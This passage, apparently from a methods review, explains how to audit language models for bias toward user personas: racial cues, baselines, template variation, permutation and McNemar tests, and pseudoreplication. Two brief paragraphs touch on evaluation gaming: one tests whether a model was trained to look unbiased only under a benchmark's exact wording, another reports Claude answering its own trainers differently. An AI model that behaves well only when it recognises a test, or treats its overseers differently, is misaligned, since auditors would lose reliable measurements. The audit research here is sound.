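Dialect is the only one of the five cues that changes the question itself. Tonneau and colleagues had a model translate their questions into African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". A native speaker checked all 546 building blocks of the questions and corrected two. The translation kept every number and hardly changed the length, so the questions still asked for the same thing. But it also changed the grammar and made the register more casual (Chicago became Chi-Town),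 and a model might respond to either change without inferring anything about who is asking. There was also no White dialect to use as a counterpart, so the study compared the translated questions with standard English.

Using past conversations to convey a user's identity also introduces the topics of those conversations, which can affect the model's answer. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added advice questions to the end of more than 34,000 real conversations whose users had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. Where groups differed significantly in the salary a model recommended, the gap between the most distant groups averaged \$342 and never exceeded \$883. Between individual conversations, the recommendation could differ by \$20,000. Discussing luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while discussing budgets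 or job hunting lowered it.

The team separated the effect of topic from that of group by comparing pairs of users. With Gemma 3 12B, salaries for two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic differed by \$1,483 on average. The average difference was \$1,508 when only the group differed and \$1,677 when only the topic differed.

Differences in topic can be part of how a disparity arises. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. An auditor who gives every group the same topics measures how the model responds to the remaining signs of identity, and will miss a disparity that works through topic.

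### Whether different cues measure the same thing

If two cues both convey that the user is Black, and the model responds to that fact, its answers should change in similar ways under both. Tonneau and colleagues take this logic from measurement theory, citing the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959). Two measures of one trait should agree, and they should agree more with each other than with measures of a different trait taken by the same method. If a questionnaire's shyness score agrees more with its honesty score than with friends' ratings of shyness, the shyness score probably reflects something about the questionnaire itself, such as how people fill in forms.

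Tonneau and colleagues applied the test to three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, using 14.8 million prompts. Users asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether something that had happened to them, such as unpaid overtime, was illegal. The questions were based on 501 prompts from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025). The correct answer never depended on the user's race or gender, and the models had to reply with yes, no or a number.

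The team conveyed race through names from three lists, stated labels, dialect, and past conversations from two collections. For each question $i$, they subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with it:

$$\delta_i = \bar{y}_i^{\,\text{cue}} - \bar{y}_i^{\,\text{none}}.$$

This gives a list of shifts for every combination of model, cue and group. The team then calculated the Pearson correlation between pairs of lists, which is 1 if the shifts rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Suppose names shift the answers to three questions by 10, 0 and −5 points, and labels shift them by 20, 0 and −10. The correlation is 1 even though labels have twice the effect, because the correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the shifts.

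Lists of shifts for Black and White users under the same cue correlated at about 0.98, while lists for the same group under different cues correlated at about 0.66. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the second correlation should be higher than the first. The shifts depended more on how the prompt conveyed race than on which race it conveyed.

Agreement depended on which cues were compared. Different lists of names correlated at about 0.99, though they had few names in common, and the two collections of conversations at about 0.92. Names correlated with stated labels at 0.84. Conversations correlated with the other cues at about 0.7, and dialect at only 0.49. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found that different cues produce different disparities, and Tonneau and colleagues cite Haq and Saldías (2026) for similar results with open-ended answers.

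Each shift subtracts the same answers to the bare question, so any chance variation in those answers enters every set of shifts and pushes all these correlations up. The cues also allowed different amounts of averaging. For each question and race, there were 100 names per list and 100 conversations per collection, but only around ten labels and one dialect version. Using a single version leaves more noise in the shifts, which probably accounts for some of dialect's poor agreement with the other cues, though it can't explain why conversations and names disagreed.

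The 0.98 could be a good sign, because a model that ignored race completely would also shift its answers in the same way for Black and White users. The figure also means that most of the shift from baseline is unrelated to race, so an auditor who attributes the whole shift to race will be badly wrong.

The disparities themselves are more direct evidence. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users in each of nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true for gender. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the Black-to-White ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024 depending on the cue, so an auditor could have reported that the model said yes to Black users either less often or more often than to White users.

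The error rates for single-cue audits in the first section (32.4% for race and 22.6% for gender) count a cue as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of cues about whether the result favoured one group, the other or neither. The majority stands in for the true answer, which is unknown. Three of the seven or eight cues in each vote were lists of names, which helps explain why names were rarely in the minority.

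The study identifies two mechanisms behind these inconsistencies. First, cues differ in how strongly they suggest the group to the model, which the team tested by showing each model the same prompts and asking it to guess the user's race. Second, cues change the language of the prompt, which the team measured by its reading level in American school grades. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue that each model attributed to a Black user, and how much each type of cue changed the reading level.

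| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B | Change in reading level (grades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.1 | +1.6 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 9.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Name (three lists) | 4.7 to 11.2 | 8.6 to 35.6 | 0 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Past conversations (two collections) | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0.2 | 0 | +4.5 to +5.1 |

A null result from an audit with names is therefore ambiguous. The model may treat Black and White users alike, or it may not have inferred from the name that the user was Black.

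Both mechanisms were associated with the answers. In regressions that compared versions of the same question, reading level was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of task and model, and the model's own guess about the user's race was significant in seven. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries \$1,239 higher when it guessed the user was Black rather than White, but only \$238 higher when the cue was meant to signal a Black user. These are only associations, and they are weak. The regressions explained less than 5% of the variation in Llama's answers.

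OLMo provides the best evidence that one mechanism can operate without the other. It never predicted that a user writing in dialect was Black, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower for the dialect prompts than for the same questions in standard English. The model may just handle this grammar differently, but someone who writes that way would still get the lower figure.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each cue's result and the range across cues, instead of a pooled average. That seems right, and the main cue should also fit the claim. If a chatbot stores users' names, an audit with names tests a situation that occurs every day, even if the model rarely infers race from them. A stated label is better for finding out how the model responds when it is given the user's race.

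### The problem with the bare question as a baseline

Comparing a model's answers to bare questions with its answers to questions that include a persona mixes the effect of the extra text with the effect of the information about the person. Suppose a model answers 90% of bare questions correctly, 84% after a biography that doesn't mention schooling, 85% after a biography of someone with a degree, and 80% after a biography of someone who left school early. An auditor who compared only with the bare questions would report that leaving school early lowers accuracy by 10 points, even though six of those points come from adding a biography at all.

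The measured effect of a persona can depend on what it is compared with. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, asked five models 100 everyday questions with different notes in the chatbot's memory, and counted the answers that left out a fact the user needed to decide safely or well. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out such a fact in 16% of answers when the memory held only facts relevant to the question. Adding three irrelevant lines raised the rate to 28%, and adding lines of similar length that described the user as anxious and bad with numbers raised it to 38%. The description raised the rate by 22 points compared with relevant facts alone, but by only 10 compared with the irrelevant lines. The choice of comparison hardly mattered for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose rates were 7%, 6% and 18% in the same order.

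Cahyono also tried one-line personas, including users who had left school at 15 or had a low income. The largest effect was on Gemini, which left out a needed fact 8 points more often when English was the user's second language. That comparison had no control prompt with an irrelevant line, and three irrelevant lines alone added 12 points, so the 8 points may have little to do with language.

The usual remedy is a neutral biography that omits the trait in question but matches the others in length, format, position and tone. This control also needs testing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave models facts about a character to play and, as a control, equally long neutral text on subjects such as Antarctica. On the study's main measure of the persona's influence, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.88 with the character's facts, 0.33 and 0.36 with two neutral texts, and 0.67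 with a shuffled biography. None of the controls produced a positive effect with the smaller Qwen 3 8B, so a correction worked out on one model can't be assumed to work on another.

Models can also assume a trait that the prompt leaves out. When Tonneau and colleagues asked for the user's race given only the bare question, Llama and OLMo nearly always guessed White, while GPT-5.2 mostly answered that it was unknown. For Llama and OLMo, comparing a Black persona with the bare question may amount to comparing a Black user with a presumed White one.

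### Changing one trait at a time

An auditor can avoid much of this by comparing two biographies that differ in a single trait, as the MIT team did when it kept the hobbies identical and changed the schooling. The shared text influences the model in both conditions, so most of its effect cancels when the two results are compared. In the invented example, the gap between the two levels of schooling is 5 points.

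As in Perez's experiment, comparing two personas without a baseline can't show which one gained and which one lost. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* compares each group with a reference identity, such as women with men, so the reference scores zero by construction. Adding the neutral biography as a third condition solves this. In the example, it shows that the graduate gained 1 point and the early leaver lost 4.

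Zhong and colleagues wanted to know why Claude behaved differently towards well-known AI researchers, who have both a famous name and a notable employer. They gave each researcher what they call a twin, with the same employer but an ordinary name shared with one of the study's ordinary users. Comparing the researcher with the twin isolates the effect of the famous name, and comparing the twin with that ordinary user isolates the effect of the employer. Claude's behaviour shifted in the same direction for the twins as for the researchers, but by less.

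### How much ordinary users differ from one another

Even with a well-matched pair, an auditor can't tell from the gap alone whether it is unusual. Any two names may get slightly different answers, so a gap between Emily and Lakisha means little until the auditor knows the typical gap between Emily and Sarah.

Zhong and colleagues dealt with this by building a reference distribution. They gave Claude the name, e-mail address and job, such as fast-food worker, from each of 70 synthetic profiles of ordinary Americans. Another 210 identities were famous AI figures, their twins, and celebrities from other fields. Claude received the same questions under every identity, about 100 per task. In one task, it chose what to do in an ethical dilemma, then stated how confident it was that it would really act that way.

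For each identity $j$, the team subtracted the average of the ordinary users, $\bar{y}_{\text{ref}}$, from the identity's own average, $\bar{y}_j$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the ordinary users' averages, $s_{\text{ref}}$, shows how unusual the result is:

$$z_j = \frac{\bar{y}_j - \bar{y}_{\text{ref}}}{s_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The largest shifts were for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. With her as the user, Claude's confidence was 5.0 points below the average for ordinary users. This is a difference of nearly eight standard deviations, so $s_{\text{ref}}$ is a little over 0.6 points. The team estimated that about half of the variance among ordinary users was chance and the rest was a lasting difference in how Claude responded to them.

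The gap between two randomly chosen ordinary users then has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points ($\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation for a single user), so gaps of up to 1.7 points are unremarkable. The average shift for famous AI figures was −1.4 points. Comparing one researcher with one ordinary user could not have established this shift, but it was highly significant with 70 identities on each side.

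A reference distribution also works without assuming a bell curve. If a persona's average lies outside the range of the 70 ordinary users, it falls where another ordinary user's average would fall only about 3% of the time (2 in 71). More reference users would allow a stricter test.

An auditor of racial bias also needs many names for each race, because two or three unusual names could produce the whole gap. *What's in a Name?* (2024), an audit of the advice models give about people with different names, reported that its disparities were not due to a few outliers.

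The reference users have to match the personas in everything except the trait under study. Zhong and colleagues used reference users who differed in job as well as name, so the spread among them is too wide to use as a comparison for an audit that changes only names. The form of the cue also matters. Claude was 11 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests with suspicion when the prompt gave her published e-mail address, but only 3.3 points less likely when it gave an address the researchers had made up from her name and employer.

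## Varying the wording of the prompt

The disparity between two personas can depend on the template, even when both personas share it. Suppose one template starts "I left school at fourteen. Here is my question", and another puts "Education: left school at fourteen" in a user profile. The model might simplify its answers after the first but not after the second. An auditor who tried only one of them would report either a large disparity or none, and that result may not hold for other templates.

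For an audit, the relevant effect of wording is how much the disparity changes between templates, not how much accuracy changes. A template that lowers accuracy by 10 points for every user does not change the disparity. Most research on wording has measured accuracy or bias scores, so it is only indirectly relevant to persona audits.

### From formatting to persona wording

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) was an early demonstration that formatting alone can change a model's accuracy. Sclar, Choi and colleagues kept the words of each prompt and changed only features such as capital letters, line breaks and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". On one task, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B varied by up to 76 points. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. Formatting could also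 change which model scored higher. When Llama 2 13B and 70B differed by at least two points with one format, another format reversed the order by at least as much 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant.

Those models are old, and some of the sensitivity came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates each. On a school science test, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when the scoring rule took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. When a second model instead judged whether the written reply was correct, the standard deviation was half a point.

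Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar problem with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the length limit cut off many replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

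Measures of bias seem to vary more than accuracy does, though mostly in size rather than direction. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of stereotypes in Bangladesh, three wordings gave GPT-4.1-mini bias scores from 0.264 to 0.475 in English, but every score for every model was positive. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured how demographic details sway models' judgements of moral dilemmas, and found that the effect had the same direction in 16 of 18 combinations of model and new wording.

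*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) examined the opposite danger, that a company could train a model to look unbiased only when given the exact wording of a published test. It had GPT-6 Luna and another closed model rate places on qualities such as their inhabitants' intelligence. Neither model showed less bias with the original wording than with four new wordings.

Some apparent sensitivity to wording is ordinary randomness, since answers can change even when the prompt stays identical. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. Across five equivalent wordings of the question, the answer changed at least once for 17.1% of model-stereotype pairs. With three prompts in each condition, answers changed in 10.5% of cases when the wording varied and in 6.3% when it stayed the same, so more than half of the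 instability would have occurred without any rewording.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, by Lutz, Sen and colleagues, comes closest to varying a persona template. The team reviewed 47 papers and identified nine common formulations, combining three formats with three ways of conveying identity. The formats were a direct role ("You are ..."), a third person ("Think of ...") and a short interview in which the persona states their identity. Five open models then wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies for 15 groups. For each group, the team counted the words that appeared significantly more often than for White or male personas. They measured disparity as the standard deviation of these counts across groups.

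Switching from a direct role to an interview reduced that standard deviation by 2.6 to 10.0 words, depending on the model, and switching from a label to a name reduced it by 3.2 to 11.4. Rephrasing the same formulation changed it by at most 1.0 word, and never significantly. In the same study, a disparity in another outcome disappeared when the format changed. When prompts told OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of the self-descriptions were not in English, compared with 0.2% for other groups. With the same explicit label in an interview, the figure was zero for every group.

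The kind of variation therefore matters more than the number of versions. Ten close paraphrases of one sentence could give nearly the same disparity and falsely reassure the auditor, while switching from a sentence to an interview changes the disparity substantially. However, two phrasings per formulation are too few to rule out an effect of phrasing.

### How much uncertainty one template adds

Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation of the true disparity across all the templates that an auditor might reasonably have used. If the auditor picks $T$ of them at random and averages their disparities, the variance of the average is

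$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + SE^2,$$

where $SE$ is the sampling standard error, which covers the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. The total standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

Suppose the template standard deviation is 3 points and the sampling standard error is 1.26 points. With one template, the total standard error is $\sqrt{9 + 1.59}$, or 3.3 points. With ten templates, it is $\sqrt{0.9 + 1.59}$, or 1.6 points. If each of the ten templates gets a tenth of the questions, the audit collects the same number of answers as it would with one template, and the sampling standard error stays the same.

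If the measured disparity is 4 points, the 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 10.4 with one template and from 0.9 to 7.1 with ten. An auditor who used one template and counted only sampling error would report 1.5 to 6.5, which looks the most precise of the three only because it omits the variation between templates.

Even with unlimited questions, the total standard error with one template would still be 3 points. Messing demonstrated the problem with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had language models judge the same pairs of answers and calculated 95% intervals from a single combination of judge and prompt. With 2,000 pairs, the intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 pairs, because they had narrowed around the wrong number. Most of that error came from the choice of judge, not the prompt,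 but the arithmetic is the same for any choice an auditor makes once and applies to every question.

### A test that counts wordings

The same mistake can produce false positives in a significance test. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) studies it in market research where language models play the consumers. In one example, a researcher wants to know which product simulated shoppers prefer. The shoppers, such as a 59-year-old professor with a high income, read messages saying that a customer wants to buy sneakers or boots, and say whether they would be interested too. Each message comes in several paraphrases.

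A common choice is the sign test, which counts the shoppers who said yes more often to sneakers than to boots and calculates how often fair coin flips would give such a lopsided count. This treats the shoppers' answers as independent, but all the shoppers read the same sentences. If a model responds more favorably to "trainers" than to "athletic casual shoes", that wording pushes many shoppers in the same direction. The count then varies more than it would with coin flips, so the test can show a preference where there is only an accident of wording. The Wilcoxon test, which also uses the size of each shopper's preference, has the same flaw.

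Helm and Priebe replace it with a permutation test that works on wordings instead of shoppers:

1. For each wording, average the difference between the two messages over all shoppers and repeated answers.
2. Average these differences over the wordings. This is the observed effect.
3. Flip the sign of each wording's difference at random, as if someone had swapped the labels "sneakers" and "boots" for that wording, and average again. Do this many times.
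4. The p-value is the share of these new averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed effect.

If there is no real preference, the labels are interchangeable, and the observed effect should be typical of those produced by randomly flipping the signs. If the wordings consistently favour one product, few random sign patterns will produce an effect as large.

In a persona audit, each wording is a template, and its difference is the disparity measured with that template. Suppose six templates give disparities of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points. There are 64 ways to assign the signs, and only two (all plus and all minus) give an average as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. If the smallest disparity were −1 instead of 1, the p-value would be 4/64, or 0.06.

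With five templates, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so a test at the 5% level needs at least six. With one template, the p-value is always 1, however many questions the auditor asks. Helm and Priebe drew the flips at random, which can give a p-value under 0.05 by chance even with five templates. An auditor with so few templates can avoid this by listing every pattern of flips.

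To measure false positives, Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of the sneakers message in half and compared the two halves. A valid test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time. With 50 shoppers, and excluding one model that always said yes, the sign test found a difference in 31% to 72% of trials, depending on the model and the number of wordings and repeats. The permutation test found a difference in 2% to 8%. In simulated data, the permutation test had the correct false positive rate in every setting, while the sign test had it only when a wording affected each shopper independently.

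These rates probably overstate the problem for persona audits. In the experiment, the two messages used different sentences, so none of the wording effects cancelled. (The paper's formal model, as written, gives both messages the same wording effects, which would cancel and make the sign test valid.) Two user personas normally share a template, so only the part of its effect that differs between them can distort the test's result. If $\sigma_T$ is small, the inflation will be small too.

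### Whether persona effects carry over

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied non-native English) tested whether persona effects measured in one setting predict those in another. The researchers gave small open models a one-line persona, such as "You accept moderate risk", then a situation and two options. They varied 57 attributes one at a time and measured how much each changed the log odds of choosing the first option (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the second).

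The experiment most relevant to auditors used six finished models and two wordings. The team predicted each persona effect under the new wording from the same effect under the old one, and scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that personas have no effect. For five models, the old effects scored between 0.69 and 0.81 without adjustment. For Qwen3 8B they scored only 0.28, but multiplying them all by one number raised the score to 0.81. The new wording had changed the strength of Qwen's persona effects but left most of their pattern intact. Fitting a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of task significantly improved on the single multiplier in four of the six models.

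Persona effects were harder to predict across models than across wordings. When the team predicted one model's persona effects from another's, with one multiplier to adjust for overall strength, the median score was 0.47. A broad pattern found with one wording is therefore reasonable evidence about how the same model responds to another wording, but the size of a particular effect needs measuring again, and a new model needs its own audit.

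The paper's main analysis concerns "gains", its term for the multiplier by which training changes an attribute's effect in a given type of task. Zhou and colleagues used the gains from one model to predict how training had changed another, adjusting only their overall size. In 40 of 42 such transfers, these gains predicted worse than a single multiplier for all attributes, and significantly worse in 29. A second adjustment removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. After the prompt's wording changed, newly estimated gains predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs of models tested. When the team changed only the worked examples in the prompt, the old gains often remained useful.

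Simply comparing the two sets of gains would have hidden this failure. When both the wording and the examples changed, the old and new gains had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. These were uncentred correlations, which, unlike the usual kind, don't subtract the average first:

$$r_0 = \frac{\sum_i g_i h_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2 \sum_i h_i^2}}.$$

Suppose two attributes have gains of 1.1 and 0.9 under the old wording and 0.9 and 1.1 under the new one. The uncentred correlation is 1.98/2.02, or 0.98, because all four numbers are close to 1. Subtracting the average of 1 leaves 0.1 and −0.1 under the old wording and −0.1 and 0.1 under the new one, and the correlation becomes −1. The average gain is the same under both wordings, but the attribute with the larger gain changes. In the real data, subtracting the average lowered the correlations to between 0.15 and 0.63.

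Auditors can make a similar mistake when they compare two templates by how far each persona shifts the answers from the bare question. The templates may seem to agree even if they rank the personas differently. Auditors can avoid this by comparing the disparities between personas under each template.

Helm and Priebe, like Zhou and colleagues, studied models that answer as the persona. The effect of wording may be larger or smaller with a user persona, as in the template "You are talking to a {} person" from *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. The statistical logic still applies, because all the answers collected with one template share that template's effect on the disparity, so a thousand of them provide only one observation of how wording matters. The error rates and prediction scores do not carry over, so an auditor of user personas has to estimate $\sigma_T$ from that audit's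 own templates.

### Choosing templates and reporting the spread

Six templates are the minimum for the permutation test, and ten are a sensible default. In the worked example, going from ten to twenty would lower the total standard error only from 1.6 to 1.4 points. Messing recommends starting with a small pilot that runs every question with every template, to find out where the variance comes from. If $\sigma_T$ turned out to be half a point instead of 3, a single template would give a total standard error of about 1.4 points, and extra questions would be a better use of the budget than extra templates.

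The templates should vary in ways that reasonable auditors would disagree about, such as whether the persona comes before or after the question and whether it is a sentence or a list. The task, the question and the answer format should stay fixed. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, show how much a change of task can matter. They asked models about a man and a woman, either with a separate question about whether each had made a toxic statement or with a single question about which of the two had made it. On a scale where 1 means a complete preference, Qwen3 30B's preference between the genders measured 0.15 with separate questions and 0.97 with a forced choice. An average of the two would describe neither task. For the same reason, auditors shouldn't mix names and labels in one set of templates.

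After choosing the templates, the auditor can either run every question with every template or give each question one template at random. Both personas must get the same template for a given question, or the comparison is no longer paired. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues sampled from their nine paraphrases to reduce the number of prompts.

For a fixed number of answers, sampling from many wordings usually gives a more precise average than using one. Gan and colleagues drew audits of 200 answers per model from a much larger set. Audits with one template missed the full set's bias score by 10.6 points on average, while audits that sampled at random from all the templates missed it by 1.9. Forcing even coverage of the different kinds of template reduced the error only slightly further, to 1.75 points. The templates also differed in task, role and tone, so sampling across wordings alone would bring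 a smaller gain.

Crossing produces more answers without adding questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives an analogy from mathematics tests. The standard deviation of scores from one draw of problems to the next was 2.65 points with 100 separate problems, but 9.24 points with ten problems in ten versions each.

Crossing also limits what the permutation test can show. If every template uses the same questions, and those questions favour one persona, the disparities will all be in the same direction and the test result will be significant. The difference may be real for those questions but absent from others like them. Giving each template its own questions avoids this problem. Crossing is still the better design for a pilot, or for an auditor who wants to know which template causes a disparity.

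Extra answers are usually more useful when they come from new wordings than from repeats of old ones. In the shoe experiment with 50 shoppers, Mistral's 14B model favoured one product. The permutation test detected this 49% of the time with five wordings and 20 repeats, and every time with 20 wordings and five repeats. Part of the improvement arises because the test can barely reach significance with five wordings.

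Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of results across formats instead of a single score. For a persona audit, it is even better to report a table of the disparity for each template, along with the average disparity, its total standard error and an estimate of $\sigma_T$. The range tends to widen as auditors add templates, so it is a poor way to compare audits that use different numbers of templates.

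The raw spread between templates also overstates how much they differ. In the example with ten templates, each has only a tenth of the questions, so its own disparity has a sampling standard error of 4.0 points ($1.26 \times \sqrt{10}$). The ten disparities would have a standard deviation of about 5.0 points, even though $\sigma_T$ is 3. Subtracting the sampling variance recovers $\sigma_T$, since $\sqrt{5.0^2 - 4.0^2} = 3$. Dividing the raw standard deviation of 5.0 by $\sqrt{10}$ gives 1.6 points, the total standard error calculated earlier.

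Auditors should choose the templates before running the audit and publish the results for all of them. If the true average disparity were zero and $\sigma_T$ were 3 points, the largest disparity among ten templates would average about 4.6 points in favour of one persona, even with no sampling error.

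## Counting observations and choosing the test

Asking a language model the same question a thousand times costs very little, but the answers show only how the model answers that question. Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one thing as if they were measurements of separate things. This mistake can occur in persona audits with questions and biographies as well as with templates.

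### Repeated answers to one question

Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran each experiment four times, so the 817 questions of TruthfulQA could yield 3,268 answers per persona. The value of the extra runs depends on $\rho$, the correlation between two answers to the same question. If the model always repeats itself, $\rho$ is 1 and the later runs add nothing. If $\rho$ is 0, each extra answer is worth as much as a new question. The design effect is the factor by which repetition inflates the variance of an average, compared with the same number of answers to separate questions. With $m$ runs per question, it is

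$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With four runs and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 3.7, so the 3,268 answers are equivalent to about 883 independent ones (3,268/3.7). A standard error calculated from all 3,268 as if they were independent would be too small by a factor of $\sqrt{3.7}$, or about 1.9.

The correlation can be much lower than 0.9. Miller describes an imaginary test whose questions range evenly from impossible to trivial for the model, which gives a correlation of one third. Running each question four times then halves the variance of the average score, while using four times as many questions would cut it to a quarter.

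The simplest remedy is to average the runs for each question first and then use the paired formula from the first section, with $n$ as the number of questions. A standard error clustered by question gives practically the same result and also copes with unequal numbers of runs. If $d_{qr}$ is the difference between the two personas on run $r$ of question $q$, and $N$ is the total number of differences, it is

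$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{q}\Big(\sum_{r}(d_{qr} - D)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each question before squaring them. If a question favours one persona on every run, its deviations accumulate and the standard error grows, whereas random deviations mostly cancel.

Standard errors also need to account for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering by passage tripled the standard error. Tonneau and colleagues' 14.8 million prompts were derived from 501 originals, so the number of independent questions is in the hundreds.

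Temperature controls the randomness of a model's answers, and some auditors set it to zero to avoid variation between runs. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study. Suppose a persona lowers the chance of a right answer from 95% to 60%. At temperature zero the model would still give the right answer, and the audit would miss the harm. A drop from 51% to 49% would look like a complete reversal. Taking a majority vote over many runs has the same flaw.

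In the MIT preprint, Poole-Dayan and colleagues don't state whether they counted the four runs as separate answers in their chi-square tests, but some results suggest that they did. Claude scored 78.17% on TruthfulQA with no biography and 75.76% for the educated Iranian man, a difference the team marked as p < 0.1. If each of the 817 questions counts once, the same test gives p = 0.25.

The larger effects don't depend on how the observations are counted. Claude's drop on SciQ from 95.6% to 69.3% for a less educated Iranian user is far beyond chance. GPT-4's drops on SciQ for the less educated users in the third set also remain significant when each question is counted once. The smallest, from 96.17% to 94.10%, gives p = 0.03.

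### Keeping the pairs together

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and throw away information. Suppose 817 questions go to a model once without a persona and once with one, and the (invented) results are these:

| | Right with persona | Wrong with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Right without persona | 594 | 60 |
| Wrong without persona | 35 | 128 |

Accuracy falls from 80.0% to 77.0%, a gap of 3.1 points before rounding. An ordinary chi-square test comparing 654 right answers out of 817 with 629 out of 817 gives p = 0.13. The test allows for one condition getting harder questions by chance, which can't have happened here because both conditions got the same questions.

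McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the answers that changed. If the persona made no difference overall, a changed answer would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like the toss of a coin. With $L$ right answers lost and $G$ gained, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G} = \frac{(60-35)^2}{95} = 6.6,$$

which gives p = 0.01. The paired standard error is 1.19 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 5.4 points. Without pairing, the standard error would be 2.03 points and the interval would run from −0.9 to 7.0.

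*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends McNemar's test for comparing models or tools on outcomes with two values. The test needs one answer per question in each condition, so treating four runs as 3,268 pairs is pseudoreplication. With several runs, the auditor should average the results for each question in each condition and use the paired standard error.

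Repeated runs often add more information about a disparity than about a single score. A hard question tends to be hard for both personas, so taking the difference removes its difficulty but not the randomness of the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared many pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons the noise from random answers usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. That implies a correlation below 0.5 between runs for the differences. With four runs, the design effect would then be at most 2.5, and the 3,268 differences would carry at least as much information as 1,307 independent ones.

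The same paper shows that, on a test of 164 programming questions, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance, a paired one needs 8, and a paired one with averaged runs needs only 2 to 4. Two personas given to one model should agree on even more questions than two different models do.

A chi-square test on pooled runs ignores both the repetition and the pairing. Ignoring the repetition makes the p-value too low, while ignoring the pairing usually makes it too high. If all four runs in the invented example were identical, the pooled test would give p = 0.003 instead of the correct 0.01. With less repetitive answers, the pooled p-value could be too high. Readers can't correct the pooled p-value from the percentages alone.

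### A biography is one item from a sample

Clark (1973) described a version of this problem in psychology with a thought experiment, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) applies to AI. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, gets slightly easier nouns by luck, tests many participants and finds a significant advantage for nouns. A second researcher draws different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results would replicate with new participants and the same words, and adding participants would make both researchers more confident. Clark called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the analysis treats a sample of words as if it were the whole language.

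In a persona audit, the questions take the place of the participants and the biographies take the place of the words.

Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that an experiment with one example per category has a functional sample size of one, however many participants it has. They give the example of research on child witnesses. Some studies found children less credible than adults, some found no difference and others found children more credible. Most filmed a single child and a single adult reading the same script. When Wells and two other colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between them. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

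Wells and Windschitl also suggest naming the example instead of the category to make the problem visible. "Claude refuses less educated foreigners more often" sounds like a finding about millions of people. If an audit instead says "Claude refuses Alexei more often than it refuses Dr Sharon Williams", readers are likely to ask whether the same is true of everyone else.

In the MIT study, Claude's SciQ scores for less educated Iranian personas depended heavily on the text of the biography. Replacing the name in a biography changed the score by 0.3 points, while replacing the text changed it by more than 10.

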